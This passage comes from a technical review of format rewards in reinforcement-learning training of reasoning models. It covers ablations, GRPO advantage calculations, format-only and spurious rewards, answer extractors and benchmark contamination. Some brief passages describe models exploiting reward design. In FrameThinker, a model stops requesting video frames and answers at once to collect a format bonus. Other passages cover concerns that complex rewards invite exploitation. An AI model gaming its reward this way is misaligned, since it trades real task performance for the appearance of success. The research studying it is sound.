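The lower accuracy is harder to interpret. *PrAg-PO* is meant to make a model reason in varied ways, and the researchers argue that this variety keeps it from relying too heavily on a single template. Removing the rewards eliminated most of the variety along with the tags. Runs with a single template and other training methods collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, so the ablated model did no worse than those runs in this respect. The experiment is good evidence that rewards can enforce several formats at once, but weaker evidence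 that a typical run with one format needs a reward to reach high accuracy.

Besides giving instructions, a template can start the model's response with the opening tag. Some templates in *PrAg-PO* do this, and the paper reports that it made training converge faster.

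## The case against format rewards

Critics of format rewards make two claims, which need different evidence. One is that the reward does harm, so the same model would reason better if trained without it. The other is that it makes no difference, because the model would pick up the layout anyway. Anyone convinced of harm should drop the reward or shrink it, while anyone convinced that it makes no difference can keep it for the sake of tidy output. The natural experiment for both claims is to train a model twice, once with the reward and once without. (The ablation in *Ring-Zero* compared two format rules and had no run without one, so it doesn't settle either claim.)

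### A penalty for answers outside the box

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the main evidence of harm in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They applied zero RL to ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, using about 8,000 mathematics problems. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they gave no reward for format. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under a stricter rule that gave −1 to any response without its final answer in `\boxed{}`.

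Under the strict rule, Llama's responses quickly grew longer while its accuracy stayed flat, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen followed the format at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

The researchers' explanation is that many base models can't follow the format at the start, so the rule punishes correct solutions. The arithmetic of GRPO shows how severe this can be. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, the number that Zeng and colleagues used. Three are correct but unboxed, four are wrong and unboxed, and one is wrong but boxed. If the −1 replaces the score for correctness, the advantages are:

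| Response | Advantage, correctness only | Advantage, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right, unboxed (3) | 1.29 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, unboxed (4) | −0.77 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, boxed (1) | −0.77 | 2.65 |

The strict rule gives the three correct solutions the same reward as the four unboxed failures, and the only response it encourages is wrong. A model in this position learns to box its answers but no mathematics until some of those boxed answers are correct.

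This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, which mostly boxed its answers early on and whose performance suffered later. Qwen's penalty may have fallen on long responses that hit the length limit before giving a boxed answer. The strict rule scores an unfinished response below a wrong answer, which would push a model toward shorter reasoning. Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

They also tried only one penalty size. The strict rule both added a penalty and removed the credit for correct unboxed answers, so the comparison can't show which change caused the harm.

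### A bonus that discouraged looking

*FrameThinker* reports a different kind of harm, a rapid fall in the number of actions its model took when a format reward was added to reinforcement learning. The model answers questions about long videos over several turns. It starts with a sparse sample of frames, and its actions are to request more frames from a chosen stretch, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. Before reinforcement learning, supervised training on 2,392 examples had taught it how to write these actions.

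They attribute this to the size of the format reward, which they describe as comparable to the accuracy reward. Answering immediately, even at random, was a safe way to earn it. Each request for frames added another risk of making a format error and receiving no reward.

An invented example shows how much the size matters. Suppose the model would be right 28% of the time if it answered at once, which is about what the original model scored on the benchmark in this experiment. Suppose also that each request for frames has a 10% chance of a fatal format error. Three requests then leave a 73% chance of finishing. For the requests to pay off on average, the model's accuracy when it does finish must reach:

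| Format reward (a correct answer earns 1) | Accuracy needed after three requests |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 1 | 76% |

*FrameThinker*'s model scored 56.1% when its reinforcement learning used only that benchmark's training questions and no format reward. At that accuracy, looking at more frames would be worthwhile with no format reward or a small one, but not with a large one.

The reported evidence is that the model took fewer actions, not that its accuracy fell, though a model that stops looking at the video will presumably do worse on questions that depend on it. Mathematics training usually has no such actions, but a long solution can carry a similar risk if the length limit might cut it off before the closing tag.

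### Training that never used a format reward

*SimpleRL-Zoo* used no format reward for its other eight models or in the main runs of Llama and Qwen, and all ten models improved. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, DeepSeek-Math-7B from 11.3% to 29.2%, and Qwen-2.5-7B from 40.3% to 55.2%. Zero RL can therefore work without a format reward, even on models that start out weak.

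Most models in these runs also didn't need a format reward to end their responses cleanly. Fewer than 5% of their responses hit the length limit. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which often ran to the limit and produced gibberish in a mixture of languages, so rewarding correctness alone doesn't guarantee clean endings.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the same choice on a larger scale in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. To their surprise, the base models already followed the format with high probability when given the right prompt, and compliance rose quickly early in training. They concluded that a more complicated reward was unnecessary and might give the model something to exploit.

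Hu and colleagues' setup still rewarded layout indirectly. The program read the answer only from between the answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else received no reward. The prompt specified answer tags and a box, and it ended with the opening think tag, so the model didn't have to write that tag. They gave no reward for a wrong answer in the right layout, so such an answer could score as high as a correct answer outside the tags, but not higher.

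The 32-billion-parameter model took a tenth of the training steps that DeepSeek used to train the same base model with the R1-Zero recipe, and it outperformed DeepSeek's model on two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. The format reward is only one of several possible reasons for the difference, because Hu and colleagues also chose their own training questions and used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO.

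Researchers who skip the format reward could teach the layout with supervised examples instead, but this may also have drawbacks. Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions for either 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. The model started out more accurate than the base model without this training, but its maximum accuracy after reinforcement learning was lower, and the gap was larger with 500 steps. Since the examples taught short reasoning as well as layout, the lower maximum may not be due to the layout.

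### Removing the bonus and finding little change

Three ablations support the claim that format rewards make no difference. In each, researchers removed the format reward from a working recipe and trained again.

In *STVG-R1*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find when an event happens in a video and which numbered object is involved. A response could earn up to 1 for the timing, 1 for the right object, and 1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the correct tags. Removing the tag reward left the training curves nearly unchanged, which the researchers attribute to the model already supporting these tags. This is expected under GRPO, where a bonus that every response earns cancels out.

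Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TPRU*, used the same starting model and tags for questions about sequences of images, such as putting the steps of a LEGO build in order. Removing the format reward lowered every score slightly:

| Benchmark | With format reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| TPRU-Test | 75.70% | 74.40% |
| MuirBench | 65.04% | 63.96% |
| LEGO-Puzzles | 42.82% | 41.64% |

TPRU-Test has 461 questions, so the gap there is six questions. The model scored 50.33% before training, so the run without a format reward still achieved about 95% of the improvement. Gao and colleagues credit the format reward with more stable training and minor gains. Scores were higher with the format reward on all three benchmarks, but rerunning the same recipe with a different random seed could easily change them this much.

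The third ablation used text only. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. Half of the reward was for correctness and half for having exactly one pair of think tags, with the opening tag at the start of the response. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 39.34% with the format half and 39.56% without it. Doubling the length of training had a slightly larger effect, raising accuracy to 39.97%.

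None of the three started from a text-only base model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has had instruction tuning, and Zhang and colleagues say their model could already use the tags. These results are good evidence that a format reward adds little once a model can follow the format, but much weaker evidence about R1-Zero, which had to learn the format during reinforcement learning.

Even a model that has to learn the format may do so quickly. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the format reward soon levelled off while accuracy kept rising. The model was trained with the format reward, however, so this result shows that the format is easy to learn but not that the model would learn it without the reward.

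### Removing the bonus and losing accuracy

The broadest comparison on text-only models favours the format reward, at least for base models. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions using a search engine. The models reason between think tags and write each query between search tags. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, in base and instruction-tuned versions, separately with PPO and GRPO, and ran each of the 12 combinations with and without a format reward.

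Their reward depends on a number $\lambda$:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, formatted | 1 |
| Right, unformatted | $1-\lambda$ |
| Wrong, formatted | $\lambda$ |
| Wrong, unformatted | 0 |

This is the same as giving a reward of $1-\lambda$ for correctness and $\lambda$ for format. $\lambda$ was 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models, so the format reward was a quarter and two thirds as large as the correctness reward, respectively. In both cases, a correct unformatted answer gets a higher reward than a wrong formatted one.

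The scores are the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions:

| Model | PPO, without → with | GRPO, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 → 38.9 | 31.2 → 38.2 |
| 7B base | 43.1 → 43.4 | 35.0 → 42.0 |
| 14B base | 47.9 → 45.9 | 46.2 → 49.1 |
| 3B instruct | 32.5 → 33.4 | 33.6 → 31.9 |
| 7B instruct | 38.5 → 37.0 | 39.6 → 37.8 |
| 14B instruct | 43.3 → 45.6 | 44.6 → 47.1 |

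Performance fell with the format reward in four of the 12 pairs, although Jin and colleagues write that the reward consistently improves it. Base models gained an average of 4.0 points, with five of six improving. Instruction-tuned models gained an average of 0.1, with three improving and three getting worse. We would expect this pattern if the reward matters mainly for models that haven't yet learned to follow a format.

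But the reason the base models gained may not apply to mathematics. A search query outside its tags never reaches the search engine, so a model that gets the format wrong has to answer from memory. The 3B base model trained with PPO gained only 2.2 points on Natural Questions, a set of general questions, but 23.5 points on Bamboogle, whose questions require combining several facts. Think tags don't give a model access to a search engine or any other tool.

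The researchers also varied $\lambda$ for the 7B base model under PPO. A small value had little effect. Larger values made training converge faster, but a very large one lowered final performance, apparently because the model optimized for format at the expense of answers.

An ablation in *MCP Bridge* (2025) also used a format that software has to read. The paper trained Qwen3 models to choose and call software tools, and scored them with F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly chosen tools. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.4% with rewards for tool choice and format, and 68.6% with the tool-choice reward alone. Each figure is the best result from several training algorithms, so the comparison is less exact.

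The ablations in *ATLAS* and *PrAg-PO*, described earlier, also favoured the format reward.

### Which format rewards did harm

The table gathers the experiments. The last column describes the run with the format term relative to the run without it.

| Study | Starting model | Format covered | Bonus or penalty | Effect of the format term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Box | −1 without a box; a correct answer earns 1 | Longer responses, no gain in accuracy, collapse |
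| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, base | Box | Same | Accuracy and length fell later in training |
| *FrameThinker* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, after supervised training | Think and action tags | Bonus comparable to accuracy | Far fewer actions |
| Zhang and colleagues, on video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Think and answer tags | Bonus of 1; content earns up to 2 | Nearly identical curves |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Think and answer tags | Bonus, size not stated | +1.3 points on TPRU-Test |
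| Taveekitworachai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Think tags | Bonus equal to accuracy | −0.2 points |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5, three sizes, base | Think and search tags | Bonus of 0.25 or 0.67 times accuracy | +4.0 points on average |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5, three sizes, instruct | Think and search tags | Same | +0.1 points on average |
| *MCP Bridge* | Qwen3-8B | Tool calls | Bonus | +4.8 points of F1 |
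| *ATLAS* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Final answer | Bonus | +1.3 points |
| *PrAg-PO* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Several layouts | Bonus with partial credit | Higher accuracy, later or no collapse |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, base | Answer tags | No bonus; untagged answers earn 0 | No run with a bonus |

The clearest harm came from format terms at least as large as the accuracy reward. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a correct answer without a box lost its credit and a further point. In *FrameThinker*, the format bonus was about as large as the accuracy reward, and a format error lost both. The small losses in some of Jin and colleagues' runs are harder to interpret because the same table includes gains of similar size.

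A large format reward doesn't always do harm. Taveekitworachai and colleagues gave format as much weight as correctness and saw almost no effect, and R1-Zero improved greatly with equal weights. The danger seems to come from combining a large format reward with a format the model often gets wrong, or with a task in which useful steps can break the format. Qwen-2.5-7B doesn't fit this explanation well, because it followed the format early on and still deteriorated under the strict rule.

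### Why a small bonus is different from a penalty

A defender of format rewards can accept the result in *SimpleRL-Zoo* and reply that it is little evidence about the effect of a bonus of 0.1. In the example with eight responses, the three correct unboxed answers would then have an advantage of 1.29, the same as with no format reward. The wrong boxed answer would get −0.60 and the wrong unboxed ones −0.81. Training would still favour boxed answers, but only over unboxed ones that were equally right or wrong.

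The important difference between format rules is whether a missing box can push a correct answer's reward below a wrong one's, not whether the rule adds or subtracts points. Under GRPO, adding 1 for a box has the same effect as subtracting 1 for a missing box, because the two rules' rewards differ by the same amount for every response and GRPO subtracts the average. A penalty of 0.1 would be as mild as a bonus of 0.1, and a bonus of 3 would be harsher than either.

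This reply works well against the harm that Zeng and colleagues describe, which occurs only when training penalizes correct answers for their format, but less well against the harm in *FrameThinker*. When every response to a question is wrong, as often happens with weak models, a bonus of 0.1 has as much effect under GRPO as a bonus of 1. If only responses that attempt an action and make a formatting error lose the bonus, training will discourage the attempt however small the bonus is. Under Dr. GRPO, a small bonus would have only a weak effect.

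A critic may also object that a bonus small enough not to override correctness may be too small to teach the layout. Jin and colleagues found this at the low end of the range they tested, but they used PPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within each question's group of responses. Under GRPO, which does, a small bonus has its full effect when the responses are all correct or all incorrect, and much less when they are mixed, so it could teach the layout without overriding correctness. None of the ablations in the table tests this directly.

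### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of the format reward would start from a base model that doesn't yet follow the format reliably, since a model that already does will show little effect. It would use the same questions, template, training algorithm and number of steps in every run. The template matters because Zeng and colleagues found that complex prompts often made training unstable for models that followed instructions poorly. If a run dropped the reward and also simplified the prompt, it would be hard to tell which change caused any difference in the results.

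The answer extractor should accept a correct answer wherever it appears, in every run and in the final evaluation. Otherwise the run without a format reward still rewards answer tags, as Open-Reasoner-Zero's did, and the final scores partly measure whether the extractor could find the answers. The reward for a correct answer should also be the same in every run, so that only the size of the format term varies, for instance 0, 0.1 and 1. A separate run should test a rule that cancels the reward for correct answers in the wrong layout.

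Testing think tags and answer delimiters separately would show whether any benefit comes from marking the reasoning or from making the answer easier to find. Each setting would need several runs with different random seeds, because many of the differences in the table are only a point or two. At least one model should come from outside the Qwen family, because every starting model in the table except Llama is a Qwen model.

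Jin and colleagues come closest to this design. They used the same questions with and without the format reward, tested models of several sizes, and let correct answers in the wrong format keep most of their credit. But their formula gave less reward for correctness in the runs with the format reward, and the format also controlled access to a search engine, so their largest gains can't be attributed to the think tags. No experiment in the table removes a small think-tag bonus when training a text-only base model on mathematics with a single template, though that would be the most informative test of the R1-Zero recipe.

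## The view that much of the measured gain is answer formatting

Another view is that much of the improvement usually credited to reasoning comes from models learning to put their answers where the answer extractor can find them. The evidence for this view concerns answer delimiters, mostly `\boxed{}`, rather than thinking tags.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning, the model ended with a boxed B. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong, so the change in format is counted as an improvement from training.

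An answer can also be missing because the model drifts into repetition. Researchers tend to call both missing and misplaced answers "format" problems, but a more tolerant extractor would recover only the misplaced ones. Training that stops the repetition makes the responses better, so the gain is more than a measurement error, although the model may have learned no new mathematics.

### Rewarding format and nothing else

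Researchers can see how much of a model's improvement comes from format by rewarding only the format. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model trained heavily on mathematics. A response earned 1 if a program could find a final answer in it, right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. They ran this on 1,209 problems, then on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail, repeated to fill every batch.

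| Training | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1,209 problems, format only | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| 1,209 problems, correctness | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| One problem, format only | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| One problem, correctness | 72.8% | 35.0% |

With 1,209 problems, rewarding format alone raised the MATH-500 score by 29.0 points, which is 77% of the 37.6 points gained by rewarding correctness. On the six-benchmark average, the share was 61%. With only the sail problem, the shares were similar, at 80% and 67%. The model rewarded for correct answers to that problem still finished ahead of the format-only model, by 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 points on average, although the two models used the box about equally often.

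The size of the gap depends on the problem. When Wang and colleagues reduced the sail problem to its last step, calculating the cube root of 2048, rewarding correct answers gave an average of 30.0%, hardly better than rewarding format alone.

All four runs also included a small bonus for varied output. Without it, format-only training on the 1,209 problems reached 61.4% on MATH-500. Even training with the bonus alone, without any reward, brought the model to 63.4% in 20 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that this gain, too, came mostly from repairing the format. If so, almost any early training signal would fix this model's format.

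Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, compared a format reward with a reward for correct answers. The format reward used a mathematics library to check that the answer was a well-formed expression. For about 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast with the format reward as with the correctness reward, and by then it had made about 85% of its total improvement. The format-only model barely improved from then until step 100.

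They repeated the comparison on other models. The scores below are averages over MATH-500 and two competition benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The last column divides the format-only gain by the correctness gain.

| Starting model | Before training | Format only | Correctness | Share of gain from format alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
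| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

The share is large for Qwen and much smaller for the Llama and Mistral models. DeepSeek-Math-7B's starting score of 0.3% probably means it almost never gave a readable answer under this template, since Zeng and colleagues measured the same base model at 11.3% on a different set of benchmarks. All six models had extra training on mathematics, so the table provides little evidence about general-purpose base models.

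To get past the plateau, Xin and colleagues added a reward for length that still required no correct answers:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } 0 \le x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, and $p$ is 0.5 by default. A response half the maximum length earns 1, one a quarter of the maximum earns 0.75, and one that reaches the maximum earns −1. With this addition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8%, compared with 53.0% with the correctness reward. More than half of that lead comes from two more correct answers on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. The correctness reward still did better on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and on the Llama and Mistral models.

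### A format reward that lost to random numbers

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., June 2025) tested rewards with little or no connection to correctness on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding any response that contained a `\boxed{}` expression raised the MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, about half the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4. Learning to earn a format reward can't explain the gain from random rewards, because they give no more reward for a boxed answer than for an unboxed one. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* points to GRPO's clipping rule as an explanation. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.02 only to 0.024 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Even random updates may therefore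 favour what the model already tends to do. If the model already tends to box its final answer, random rewards could strengthen that habit too, but the scores alone don't show that.

Clipping can't fully explain the gains from answer-free rewards. Xin and colleagues turned clipping off when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with their format-and-length reward, and its score still rose from 36.6% to 55.0%.

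*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same group, reports that the gains also failed to carry over to other model families. This fits the lower shares that Xin and colleagues found outside Qwen. However, OctoThinker, a Llama model with further mathematical training, gained 11.7 points from a format reward. How a base model learned mathematics, and how badly it presents its answers before training, may matter more than its family.

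A low starting score makes these gains look larger. In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including an early version of *Spurious Rewards*, underestimated their base models. They say that a trained model should at least beat the same base model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* lists the format reward's gain as 16.4 points in that early version and about zero after adjustment.

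Wang and colleagues' results support the criticism. Showing Qwen2.5-Math-7B the sail problem with its solution raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Reinforcement learning on the same problem reached 79.2%.

### Missing answers in the Qwen models

If format training only moved answers into the box, a grader that ignored the box would find no improvement. Wang and colleagues checked this by having another model, QwQ-32B, look for a correct answer anywhere in each response. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's results on MATH-500 as it trained on the sail problem with the correctness reward.

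| Step | Responses with a box | Accuracy, standard extractor | Accuracy, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% | 71.8% |
| 1300 | 96.6% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| 1860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

The two accuracy columns nearly match from the start, so the base model rarely put correct answers outside the box. It often gave no answer. When asked to find the roots of a cubic equation, it repeated the question and then wrote the word "Highlight" over and over. Wang and colleagues found repetition at the end of up to about 40% of this model's MATH-500 responses, 20% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A reward for giving any final answer discourages such endings, which may be why it helps the Qwen models so much.

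The table also supports the main reply to the formatting view. Box use levelled off by step 60, but accuracy then rose another 4.2 points as scored by the extractor and 4.0 as scored by QwQ-32B. Formatting can't explain those points, but they are only about a ninth of the total improvement.

More of the reasoning gain may have come in the first 60 steps, when box use and accuracy rose together. The format-only runs help separate the two effects, because a model that learned to box about as often without a correctness reward finished several points lower. On this evidence, formatting explains most of the improvement on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and rewarding correct answers adds a smaller gain.

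### When format training ruined accuracy

In an experiment from June 2026, rewarding only the format lowered accuracy instead of raising it. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with a prompt that asked for the final answer in answer tags. Format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The answer extractor took the last number in each response whether or not it was inside tags, so missing tags could not have caused the fall.

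The experiment used one random seed and 50 test questions. Accuracy fell from the equivalent of about 11 correct answers in 50 to about one. The small test set can't explain a drop that large, but another seed might have produced a smaller one.

By step 20, compliance had reached 0.968 and accuracy had already dropped to 0.060, so most of the damage happened while the model was still learning the format. This timing doesn't fit well with the possible explanation that once every response has the tags, the advantages are zero and nothing protects accuracy. If the model included the tags more often when it skipped its working, GRPO would have taught it to skip the working too. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't measure how much working the responses contained.

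The results may differ because the starting models differ. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often fails to reach an answer, but it solves many problems when it does. Training it to earn the format reward therefore also gets it to give answers it could already work out. Its pre-training probably included many worked solutions that end in a box, so learning to write the box may also lead it to write out the working. Instruction tuning had already taught Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to finish its replies, so format training had less to improve, and a format-only reward gave no incentive to keep reasoning carefully. The experiments also differ in model size, delimiter and training problems, so they don't show that the starting model is the cause.

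The collapse is weak evidence about the usual recipe, which also rewards correctness. In a further run with the reward weighted 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325.

### Reading the same outputs with two extractors

Format-only training shows what a format reward can do, but not how much of an ordinary reported gain comes from formatting. Changing the answer extractor can change a score considerably even if the model stays the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a shift of up to 10 points on MATH from answer extraction alone.

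Lyu measured the effect on models that other groups had already trained and released. The method has four steps:

1. Generate responses to the same questions from a base model and from the model trained from it.
2. Score both sets with an extractor copied from public code. The difference is the reported gain, $g_{\text{rep}}$.
3. Score the same responses with one fixed extractor that accepts an answer in a box or plainly stated in the text. The difference is the gain in answers, $g_{\text{fix}}$.
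4. Subtract. What remains is the format gain, and its share of the reported gain is

$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

The fixed extractor looks for an option letter in a box, after phrases such as "the answer is", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none, the response counts as wrong for either model.

The runner's speed comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On 500 of these, Lyu compared Qwen2.5-7B with the model that Zeng and colleagues trained from it in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The extractors disagreed widely about the same outputs:

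| Extractor | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Two that look only for a box | +30.6 points |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | +9.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math's, which also reads letters in the text | +1.0 point |
| simple-evals', which looks for a line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Formatting accounts for 20.8 of the 30.6 points gained (30.6 − 9.8), or 68%. The remaining 9.8 points probably still overstate the gain that isn't due to formatting. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses but in only 7 of the trained model's, and Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the correct letter in 43 of the base model's 56.

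Lyu then pooled 46 comparisons, each combining one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one public extractor. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests outside the mathematics the models trained on. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. Formatting accounted for 82% of the total gain measured with the public extractors (95% interval 77% to 87%). Across the four model pairs, the share of responses with a readable answer that contained a box was 29.5% for the base models and 66.9% for the trained models.

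Because Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, its rules might have produced the result. As a check, two Claude models read 2,720 of the responses without knowing which model had written them or which answer was correct, and a third settled their disagreements. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%, but no human has repeated the check.

The 82% figure also depends on other choices. It includes only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, and it falls to 75% if every comparison with a non-zero reported gain is included. The share was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and 86% when it didn't. The choice of public extractor mattered more. The shares were 85% and 83% for the two extractors that read only boxed answers, but 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's extractor.

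A format gain doesn't require a format reward, since the *SimpleRL-Zoo* models were trained without one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which reuses those models, also notes this.

The 82% format share doesn't apply to mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500 and the grade-school problems of GSM8K, at least 96% of responses with a readable answer had a box, before and after training, and extractors that read only boxed answers showed almost no format gain. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' comparison of extractors, in which Qwen models' formatting problem in mathematics was mainly missing answers. Lyu's method doesn't attribute gains from newly supplied answers to format. In a pilot with another prompt, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its MMLU responses, and the format share was only 31%, because most of the remaining gain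 came from stating an answer at all.

The 82% also doesn't describe the gains that developers have published, because Lyu generated new responses with new prompts and used box-reading extractors on benchmarks they weren't designed for. The same problem could still affect published results, since at least 13 of the 17 multiple-choice results that Lyu traced in recent releases came from programs that extract answers from generated text.

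The result was very different for the largest pair Lyu could analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed its answer in 99.2% of responses when the prompt asked for a box, and the trained model did so in only 14.8% when the prompt didn't ask. Training had therefore done little to change whether answers were boxed, and nearly all of the reported gain came from the answers themselves.

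Before generating these responses, Lyu had said that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. But this pair also differs from the others in training recipe and developer, so size may not be the reason. The 82% figure is also limited because its four pairs all come from one research group, and three of them start from Qwen models.

### Whether the models had seen the test questions

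Test contamination is a rival explanation for the gain. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's pre-training text, even a meaningless reward might improve its score by making it more likely to recall the answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether models had been trained on benchmark problems by giving them only part of each problem. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. A model can hardly answer half of a set of incomplete questions by reasoning, so this is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

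Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations. Rewarding correct answers on these problems steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model, so the earlier gains from meaningless rewards had depended on the benchmark.

Wu and colleagues didn't test a format-only reward on the new problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the format gain is recall. Formatting and recall can also both contribute to a gain, since a model that remembers an answer but drifts into repetition only has to finish its response to score. Wu and colleagues themselves attribute much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 to the model adapting to the prompt template.

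This overlap makes it hard to label individual questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which looks for memorised answers inside the network, treats questions as leaked if a model answers them wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. But a model can start answering a question correctly because it now finishes its response, whether or not it had seen the question before.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that meaningless rewards can help even without contamination, in part because the datasets used for training aren't among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. A list of sources is weaker evidence than a test of what the model can recite, particularly for a model trained on huge amounts of web text.

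The effect of formatting is easier to separate from recall on questions that the model can't recite. Minerva Math, a set of 272 problems, nearly meets that condition. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of its problems when given the first 60% of each. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, format-only training on 1,209 problems raised the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 8.1% to 17.6% on this benchmark, and the correctness reward raised it to 32.4%. Recall probably doesn't explain the 9.5-point gain from format alone, assuming that the smaller model hadn't memorised more than the larger one.

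Those 9.5 points on Minerva Math are 39% of the correctness reward's gain, compared with 77% on MATH-500. With the single sail problem, the shares were closer, at 65% on Minerva Math and 80% on MATH-500. Contamination may therefore make formatting look more important on MATH-500 than it is on unfamiliar questions. Minerva Math may also be harder, so the model would have fewer correct answers that could earn credit through better formatting.

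## Whether the base model already follows the format

The three views differ first on whether the starting model already follows the format. A format reward can teach a layout only if the model uses it sometimes but not always. If no response has the tags, training has no example to reinforce, and if every response has them, the reward cancels out of the advantages. Two groups could therefore run the same recipe on different models and correctly reach opposite conclusions about the reward.

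### Between never and always

Suppose again that each rollout has the same independent probability $p$ of passing the format check. In a group of $G$ rollouts, the probability that at least one passes and at least one fails is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

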